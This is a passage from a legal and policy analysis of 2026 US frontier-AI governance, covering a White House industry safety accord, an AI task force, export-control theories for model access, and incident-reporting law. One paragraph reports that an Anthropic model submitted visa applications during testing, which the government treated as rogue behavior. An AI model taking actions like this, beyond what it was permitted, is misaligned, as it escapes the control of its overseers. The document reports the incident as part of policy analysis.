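
The administration then turned from particular models to developers' safety practices. On September 29, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centered on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Later accounts list xAI's owner, SpaceX, as the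 signer instead of xAI.

The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". At its unveiling, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono saw the accord as a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

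The same day, Trump signed the order on the term "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). On October 4, he used his social media platform to announce a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, the AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

Clayton's vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense. Trump said the group would coordinate the federal government's work on AI but did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

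A president can set up a coordinating group without a new law, but unless some statute says otherwise, the SI Force can compel a developer only through an agency that already has that power. The Commerce Department was the agency that acted against Anthropic in June. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, is not among the Force's four leaders, but he could presumably still act at their request.

The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".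 The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account given to Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The Force had taken its first action a few days earlier. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The Force responded by telling all AI companies to report rogue behavior and fix it immediately, and its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

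As Stan quotes it, the warning sets no penalty and cites no law, although it sounds like an order. Michael was to build a system through which developers would report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the accord.

### The deadline for hiring auditors

The Force's leaders met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. By then, each company also "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord.

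The deadline applies to hiring, so a company could meet it by signing a contract on December 31. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. How useful an auditor is also depends on what the company lets it examine and whether it can publish its findings. An auditor that sees only documents prepared for it will learn much less than one that can test unreleased models and question the people who trained them.

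The commitments go beyond cybersecurity. The White House statement, quoted in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), assigns the auditor to monitor "model safety". It also says that the companies' controls should monitor the "alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". These controls would therefore cover a model that breaks into a computer without an attacker directing it, whereas the June order's benchmark measures only whether a model has the skill to break in.

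But the example in the statement is about computer systems. A model might deceive its developer, or quietly do poor work on safety research, without accessing anything it shouldn't. The broad term "model safety" could cover such behavior if the auditors and companies choose to read it that way. The government has made alignment part of the accord but left the signers to decide much of what alignment means.

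A developer that pledged to hire an auditor can refuse to do so without breaking the law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding, and Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so the dates do not apply to them. A signer that missed the deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps anger from the White House. After June, a company might reasonably worry about what form that anger would take, but officials have not said they would use export controls to enforce the accord.

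### Whether this adds up to a license

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) writes that the United States already has a "new de facto AI model licensing system" for frontier models. Conner asks which models it covers, who can see its terms, and whether developers may share models with foreign governments. Conner had argued in the August article for the Center for American Progress that the system amounts to a license.

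Conner concedes that no single step created a license but argues that the steps work together. Through the framework, the administration sets standards for models, influences who gets them early and has a say in when the public gets them. Then it showed what can happen to a company that resists by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Every later developer knows about the shutdown, so officials don't have to threaten anyone openly. Conner thinks OpenAI certainly took note of it before agreeing to limit GPT-5.6.

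The counterargument is that no law requires any developer to take part. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the review gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, and the order itself disclaims any licensing requirement. OpenAI described the government's words as a request. The accord is voluntary too. On this view, companies are cooperating with a government whose concerns they partly share, and the review isn't a license because the government's influence over them is not a legal requirement.

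Applying the marks of a license to each event helps to show where the two sides really disagree.

| Event in 2026 | Must a developer get permission first? | Can officials refuse? | Is there a penalty for going ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2: executive order | No | No | No |
| June 12: export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not for the original release; yes for foreign access afterward | Yes | Yes, under export law |
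| June 26: limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Not by law, but OpenAI waited | In effect, they delayed the public launch | Unknown, because OpenAI complied |
| August: voluntary framework | No, by officials' account | No, by officials' account | None announced |
| September 29: accord | No | No | No |
| October: demand to report rogue behavior | No | No | A warning with no stated penalty |
| December 3: deadline for auditors | No | No | None stated |

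The export control is the only event with a clear legal penalty, but it doesn't closely resemble a license to release a model. Fable 5 was already on the market, and the government acted because of a problem discovered after release, which makes the control more like a recall. It also couldn't have been a punishment for skipping the voluntary review, since officials had only just begun to design that review. By Sacks's own account, Anthropic's offense was refusing a request to fix or withdraw a model.

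With GPT-5.6, the government did get its way before a public release, but nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had gone ahead. Conner's argument depends on what happened to Anthropic's models having made OpenAI less free to refuse. The timing supports this. Two weeks after the shutdown, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI gave up its planned launch, and its chief executive openly regretted the change. But OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including a wish to give defenders a head start.

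Conner overstates some of the evidence. The article claims that the "green light" reported in July formalized government approval of releases, but the phrase was Axios' own, and a news report can't make an approval process formal. Conner also sees a "stark contradiction" between the June export control and the order's disclaimer. That is fair as a political point, but the disclaimer never limited export controls.

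The reply's bigger weakness is that it answers a question about practice by citing the order's text. The order contains no penalty, but that offers little comfort to a developer deciding whether to refuse a request, because the letter to Anthropic didn't rely on the order. Developers of closed models with strong hacking skills have good reason to think that they could lose their product within hours if they refuse. For them, the review was probably close to a license in the summer of 2026.

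That conclusion is harder to extend to the rest of the industry or the rest of the year. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, so their developers have nothing to apply for. The accord and its deadlines concern how companies supervise their models, and no release depends on them. One company's shutdown and another's two-week delay are also a small sample. If a developer declined a review, released a strong model and suffered no consequences, Conner's argument would look much weaker.

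Conner accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have stopped Mythos, but objects to leaving the decision to the president alone. If the list of trusted partners is secret, for example, an administration could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold it from the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a favored competitor release its own. These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble detecting them.

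Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress needs to set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. A formal license of this kind would be stricter than the present arrangement in that developers could no longer decline it. But it would also give them a published standard to meet and a procedure for appealing a refusal, neither of which OpenAI had in June while it waited to launch GPT-5.6.

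## Whether giving access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department's power over Anthropic in June covered only exports, so its letter was lawful only if Anthropic exports something each time a foreign national types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer. Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein thought the government had a "facially plausible" legal framework. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, working from the published text, called its legal backing "novel and uncertain".

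### Exports that never leave the country

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations. *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) gives the basic meaning of an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Mailing a chip to Brazil and emailing a blueprint there are both exports.

An export can also take place entirely inside the country. According to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export. The law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in Texas who explains a controlled design to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa has exported it to Brazil. If the colleague has a green card, there is no export, because lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

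"Technology" here means only information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing recipe. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, and object code is the version a computer runs. The definition of a deemed export includes source code "but not object code", so a company can give a program's object code to a foreign employee in Texas without exporting it, although sending the same code to Brazil is an ordinary export.

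Under the text in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15* (2016), a "release" to a foreign person happens when that person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone shares the technology or source code with them in speech or writing. A visitor who sees a sealed machine doesn't learn how to build it, so the owner has released nothing.

Most exports don't need a license. BIS usually requires one in two situations. In the first, the item is on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and rules about destinations. In the second, the exporter knows, or hears from BIS, that the item is likely to reach a user or serve a purpose that the regulations restrict. Is-informed letters fall under the second, so BIS can use them for items that aren't on the list.

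### Weights, prompts and answers

Sending a model's weights abroad is an export under any interpretation of the rules. If a developer copies the weights from a server in Oregon to one in Singapore, it has transmitted an item out of the United States. The developer would probably not need a license today, because the control list has no entry for model weights, but BIS could require a license by letter.

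A foreign employee's work with the weights at the developer's American office is slightly harder to classify. Rozenshtein regards the weights as the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review considers access to them "probably" a release. But weights are numbers that only a computer can use, so they look rather like object code, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. BIS briefly classified weights as technology in an entry on the control list, but it deleted that entry in November 2026.

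A foreign customer who prompts a hosted model doesn't receive the weights. The developer runs the model on its own servers and sends back an answer. If the customer is in Paris, some text has left the United States but the model hasn't. If the customer is a French student in Ohio, nothing has left, and the Commerce Department has to show that the developer released technology or source code to the student, which Harvard Law Review calls "a considerable stretch". Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the letter extends technology-transfer laws to "the mere usage" of a model.

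A model's answer can itself sometimes be an export. Suppose a customer abroad asks how to make a part for a controlled missile, and the model supplies necessary details that aren't public. The developer has then sent someone abroad information for producing a controlled item. An engineer who emailed the same details would need a license for many destinations. Rozenshtein suggests that this reasoning could also cover answers that help with cyberattacks, because the regulations control some of the equipment and software for conducting them.

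This theory gives the department a reasonable basis for controlling certain answers. It is harder to use against a whole model, because most of a model's answers have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disagreed about. The letter didn't mention individual answers or name any controlled items they might help build.

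The easiest case is openly published weights, which another provision, § 734.7, exempts from the regulations as published software. A developer that lets anyone download and share its model is therefore not subject to export control for that model, wherever the downloader lives. BIS might try to order a developer not to publish, but that would raise serious free speech problems. Export law therefore has the same gap as the August framework, which reportedly leaves out open models.

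### The likely argument for the June letter

The department never had to defend its letter in court. Judging by the laws it cited, its argument would probably run like this:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are technology or software that the export regulations cover.
2. Anthropic exports or releases a model by letting a foreign national use it.
3. Foreign use creates an unacceptable risk of helping a hostile country's military intelligence, so the department may demand a license by letter under § 744.22.
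4. If § 744.22 isn't enough, the department may impose an interim control on emerging technology under 50 U.S.C. § 4817.

The regulations cover most American software, so Anthropic's main objection to the first premise would be that published software is exempt. Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out" for the company. Giving access to Fable was an export only if using the model amounts to receiving it. But in that case, Anthropic had already distributed Fable to the public when the letter arrived, and the exemption arguably applied. The department could answer that software counts as published only if people are free to pass it on, whereas AI developers typically forbid customers to copy their models. That is a good answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that customers receive the model.

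BIS's past statements count against treating use as a release. When it revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release. Potential access isn't one either, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A company that offers a program over the internet lets customers use it but keeps the program, and a hosted model works the same way.

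The government could reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign labs extracted its models' capabilities this way, so it can't easily dismiss the danger as theoretical. If a foreign lab can acquire much of a model's ability just by using it, the difference between using a model and receiving it matters less.

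Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. Engineers can work backward from object code to source code, though the process is slow and difficult, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If that possibility doesn't create a release, distillation shouldn't either. The comparison is imperfect, because the exclusion applies only to people inside the United States. Even so, distillation gives the department's position only weak support. A lab that distills a model needs an enormous number of answers, and it gets a new model that imitates the old one, not the original weights. The risk might justify a limit on bulk querying, but it hardly justifies banning a Canadian lawyer who asks ten questions a day.

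The department might also cite a clause on "access information", which includes things like passwords and decryption keys. Anyone who uses such information to cause a release needs the same authorization as for an export. A customer's login resembles a password, but it gives access to a chat window, not to the weights. The department would still have to show that using the model reveals the model's technology.

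The third premise has a different problem, because the rule it relies on is narrow. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* concerns the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a further group of countries that includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Russia's GRU is one such service. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, producing, operating or repairing certain military items to support such a service. BIS may tell a company that it needs a license if there is an "unacceptable risk" of such a use, and it reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

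The rule's origins suggest the same narrow purpose. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End Use and End User Controls* (2021) explains that Congress had directed the president to control exports connected with weapons of mass destruction and "foreign military intelligence services". Congress also asked for controls on what Americans do in connection with those services. A ban on giving the GRU access to a model might therefore be lawful even if that access isn't an export, but it would affect very few of Anthropic's customers.

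The June letter, by contrast, covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies, and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of such a finding and whether other public models, including open ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

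According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce's earlier is-informed letters about semiconductors named particular customers and often came before a broader public restriction. The article said that using such a letter was not new but called the breadth of the Anthropic directive "unprecedented".

The government could defend that breadth by citing the rule's reference to "diversion". A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account under a false name or go through a company in another country, so a ban on Chinese users alone might not work. This worry is sensible, but it applies to any online service. If it were enough to justify the breadth, BIS could use § 744.22 to restrict almost any sale to any foreigner, and there would be little point in listing the countries.

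The power to impose interim controls under the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), suits frontier models better. It applies to emerging technology that is essential to national security, and a model that can find thousands of unknown software flaws plausibly qualifies. The word "interim" also suggests that Congress wanted officials to be able to act before completing a full review.

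The four House members pointed to the next paragraph of the statute, which they read as requiring an interagency process and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology. They asked whether the department had gone through that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. This requirement comes from the export statute itself, so the general exemption of export controls from ordinary rulemaking procedures doesn't settle whether the department could skip the process. Even if the department had followed every step, it would still have to show that using a model counts as an export, because a power to control exports of an emerging technology doesn't change the definition of an export.

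Treasury has a law that fits online services better. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can block many kinds of transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency, and Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Commerce can't simply use Treasury's powers, because the two departments act under different statutes.

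The letter was easiest to justify legally for foreign employees who could handle the weights. It was much harder to justify for ordinary customers, who made up nearly everyone it affected. A court might still have upheld the letter, since judges often defer to officials on national security.

A future letter might harm American users less. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If the company can use this data to identify foreign nationals, it could cut them off and keep serving everyone else.

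### A lawsuit without a ruling

One customer did challenge the letter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the federal government in Washington on June 23, alleging that losing access had significantly harmed its business (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it had relied on to build and run its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The second argument might not have helped much, because the protection for such materials limits the emergency powers act, and the letter cited the export statute.

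The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored foreign access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, a Spencer Fane lawyer for Legion, said the case was about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Anthropic had a more direct reason to sue but chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggested that other companies might also get faster and better results that way. This is probably good advice for a company that is losing customers every day, but it may leave the department's legal theory untested for a long time. The department can use it again, and the next developer will know no more than Anthropic did about whether a court would accept it.

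### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein explains that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to American software that foreigners use over the internet.

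The vote is evidence against the department's reading of existing law, because the bill would add little if remote use were already an export. But it isn't proof, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and courts give little weight to one chamber's view of a law that an earlier Congress passed.

The Senate would also have to pass the bill, and there is no sign that it has. On June 26, House members Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a separate measure, the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports their complaint that foreign companies could still rent the advanced chips that export controls stop them from buying. Their modest bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

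The Remote Access Security Act wouldn't automatically restrict hosted models, because it concerns controlled technology and model weights are no longer on the control list. But if it became law, BIS could restrict a hosted model by adding it to the list or sending its developer a letter, without having to claim that every conversation with the model releases its technology.

### The control on weights that never took effect

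Model weights were once on the list because of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on January 15, 2025. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added a list entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the controls were meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying the best models and chips to places that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the requirements.

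On May 13, two days before that deadline, BIS announced under President Trump that it was abandoning the rule. But the rule remained in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The list entry for weights disappeared at the same time.

Some commentary gives earlier dates. Rozenshtein wrote that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay places the rescission in May 2025. The entry for weights was still formally part of the regulations when Anthropic received the June letter, although the essay treated it as an unlikely basis for the letter because BIS had rescinded the rule. Even so, the department would have had trouble suddenly enforcing a rule it had disowned a year earlier. The entry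 also would not have served most of the letter's purpose, since it controlled weights and did not mention people who only prompt a model.

### Controlling the chips instead

In the same November document, BIS found a way to restrict some remote computing without calling it an export. BIS (2026) said the aim was to align the rules for remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, though BIS issued it.

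A Chinese company that can't import advanced American chips can easily get around the chip controls by renting time on the same chips in another country. To address this, the BIS rule now requires a license to ship the chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

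The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Suppose a data center in Norway wants to rent 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million units, to a Chinese developer. An exporter who knows about the plan needs a license to ship the chips. Splitting the work between two sites doesn't remove this requirement if the sites are linked and work as a unit.

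The duty continues after the chips arrive, so if the Norwegian data center starts with local customers and later rents computing power above the limit to a Chinese company, it needs a license for the change. Data centers that were already providing such services when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a license. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

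BIS had already tried a smaller version of this approach in January 2026, when one of its conditions for licensing certain chip exports to China required the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. The November rule applies the idea to data centers around the world. BIS also added a separate license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are excepted.

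Controlling chip exports is legally firmer than controlling access to a model because a chip is a physical item on the control list, and shipping it abroad is plainly an export. BIS doesn't have to argue that a renter in Beijing has received anything. It can attach a condition to the chip based on how the owner will use it, much as § 744.22 does for items that might help foreign military intelligence. Export law also treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, so BIS has a basis for acting after delivery.

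The procedure was also sounder. BIS published the rule and applied it to a class of companies. The rule took effect immediately, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster still expects disputes and calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data center arrangements "contestable".

An American company that installs chips in Virginia hasn't exported them, so the rule's new license requirement doesn't appear to stop it from renting them to a Chinese customer. The rule also doesn't restrict the use of a finished American model, so it would have given the department no power over Fable 5 in June.

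## Critical infrastructure and incident-reporting law

The United States protects domestic power grids, banks, hospitals and phone networks through a body of law separate from export controls, which concern foreigners. Since June 2026, officials have used parts of this domestic law in response to models like Mythos. Nearly all of it imposes duties on the organizations that run essential services, and it affects AI developers mostly as suppliers to those organizations.

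### What makes an organization critical

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A 2013 presidential directive divided this infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, financial services, health care, communications and information technology, and gave each a lead federal agency.

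A company doesn't apply to join a critical infrastructure sector, and often isn't told that it belongs to one. Membership alone brings few duties, and binding rules come from other statutes, one industry at a time. Power companies, for example, must meet security standards for the grid under the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Pipeline operators had mostly voluntary guidelines until 2021, when a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel line. The Transportation Security Administration, which already had legal authority over pipelines, then ordered operators to report attacks and strengthen their defenses. CISA leads the information technology sector but has no similar authority over software companies.

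These rules mostly apply to the operator, whatever software it uses. If a utility lets an AI agent manage its substations and the agent causes a blackout, regulators will go to the utility. The agent's developer would normally answer only to its customer, under their contract.

Some rules extend to suppliers. Banks must notify their regulator of a serious computer incident within 36 hours, and certain companies that provide services to banks must warn them about disruptions likely to last four hours or more. A developer whose hosted model did a bank's core work might fall under this rule, but it would have to report only that the model had stopped working properly, and would not have to report a new hacking capability.

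The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* suggests that developers watch the classified benchmark in the June order. It suggests that hospitals, financial firms and utilities watch for CISA directives and consider joining the new clearinghouse for software flaws.

### Whether a lab, a data center or a model could qualify

A frontier lab probably already belongs to the information technology sector, because that sector includes companies that supply software and online services. Its data centers would fall under the same sector or under communications, since the 2013 directive has no separate sector for them.

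A hosted model is harder to classify as critical infrastructure, mainly because the statute covers virtual systems only if they are vital. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for eighteen days in June, the reported damage was commercial, and many customers could switch to another model. A model could become vital if enough hospitals and utilities came to depend on it and couldn't quickly replace it.

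Officials also keep narrower lists of especially important infrastructure. President Obama's Executive Order 13636 of 2013 created one for infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic, but barred officials from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services, two categories that arguably both include chatbots. In 2024, President Biden told CISA to compile a confidential list of "systemically important entities". That list could more easily include an AI lab because it names organizations rather than products.

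A lab on such a list might get threat briefings, security clearances for some staff and priority when it asked CISA for help. But the government would not gain the power to test the lab's models or delay their release.

The legal definition also fits poorly with most worries about frontier AI. It is based on the harm from losing a system, but a model that can take over a hospital's network is dangerous while it is running. Calling the model critical infrastructure would give officials a reason to keep it running, which is the opposite of what the Commerce Department did to Fable 5.

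### The directive of June 10

In the June order, Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian federal systems. Eight days later, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, setting out which software flaws agencies must fix first. The power to issue such directives comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 and doesn't extend to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

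CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria for ranking a flaw:

- it affects a system exposed to the public internet
- attackers can fully automate its use
- it lets them take control of the system
- there is evidence that attackers are already using it

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Less urgent flaws can wait, some of them until the next system upgrade. Agencies have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting these deadlines.

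The three-day limit is ambitious. CISA officials said organizations took a median of 43 days in 2025 to fully fix flaws on the agency's list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1 percent of flaws would have needed a fix within three days, and 60 percent could have waited for the next upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expected three-day deadlines to come up often and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

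The directive is partly a response to AI models, which have shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it. But it regulates only patching, so a developer that doesn't sell to the government could ignore it. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that the directive doesn't apply to contractors, but that agencies must check whether their contracts allow them to comply.

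The directive affects cloud companies more directly. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, made new rules on finding and fixing flaws mandatory by December 7 to match the directive (FedRAMP, 2026). A lab that offers its model to agencies through an approved cloud service therefore has to consider these rules, even without an order from CISA.

A directive can also target a specific product. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security used one to make civilian agencies remove antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. CISA could presumably do the same to an AI model it considered a danger to federal networks. The developer would lose some government customers, but everyone else could keep using the model.

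CISA may not have enough staff for its new work. In July, the law professor Kevin Frazier told Tews (2026), in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, that the agency had lost workers and was not rehiring nearly fast enough. By September, it was close to filling hundreds of vacancies, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

### Gold Eagle's first months

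The clearinghouse that Trump assigned to the Treasury opened on July 14, twelve days after its deadline, under the name Gold Eagle. It is meant to keep AI-assisted searches for software flaws from overwhelming the people who have to fix them. If five companies scan the same program with similar models, they may all send its maintainers the same report, along with others that are wrong.

Gold Eagle receives vulnerability reports through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software on the platform helps analyze and rank the reports. Engineers from industry and government then identify the most urgent flaws and help fix them. A senior official told reporters that Anthropic's Mythos would be among the models used to search for flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

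Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and it cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described it as mainly a way to coordinate repairs. At the launch, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had begun to take in and rank flaws, but did not say how many it had received or helped to fix. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that the clearinghouse's value was still unclear.

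The experts in that article disagreed about whether the government needed a clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job well and that any federal role belonged to a properly staffed CISA. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw "real value" in checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected, if the government did it well. But she thought the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts and Treasury lacked the relationships the work requires.

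Moussouris also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws is a "juicy target". This seems the most serious objection. Gold Eagle would waste some money if it were ignored, but a hostile government that broke into it would get a list of weaknesses that officials had already checked and ranked.

Companies also worry about lawsuits, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability when they share certain information about threats and defenses. A senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. The act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap keeps it in force until December 11. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through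 2035.

Gold Eagle takes reports of vulnerabilities, not incidents. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), also from Wiley, tells companies to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels.

### The 2022 reporting act and its unfinished rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The government had relied on victims to report attacks voluntarily, and incidents such as the Colonial Pipeline attack had shown how much it could miss. CIRCIA would make reporting compulsory, but only after CISA issues a final rule.

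CISA proposed its CIRCIA rule on incident reporting for critical infrastructure in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, then aimed for September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). It sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1. The rule was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

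The final text of the rule isn't public, so the 2024 proposal is only a guide to what companies will have to do. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says companies might still try to influence points such as who is covered, what triggers a report and what a report must contain. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

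Under that proposal, an organization in a critical infrastructure sector would have to report if it exceeded the federal size limit for a small business in its industry. Some smaller organizations would also have to report, including those that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations. It would very likely cover a large AI lab.

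Four kinds of "substantial" incident would trigger a report:

- a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organization's systems
- a serious effect on the safety or resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its business or services
- unauthorized access to its systems or private information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider

The organization would have to report such an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. It would have to report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If new facts emerged, it would have to update its report.

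If a covered organization didn't report, CISA could ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the matter to the attorney general. The law also generally bars government agencies from regulating an organization using information they got only from its CIRCIA report. This restriction encourages honest reports, but it makes CIRCIA a poor basis for controlling a frontier lab.

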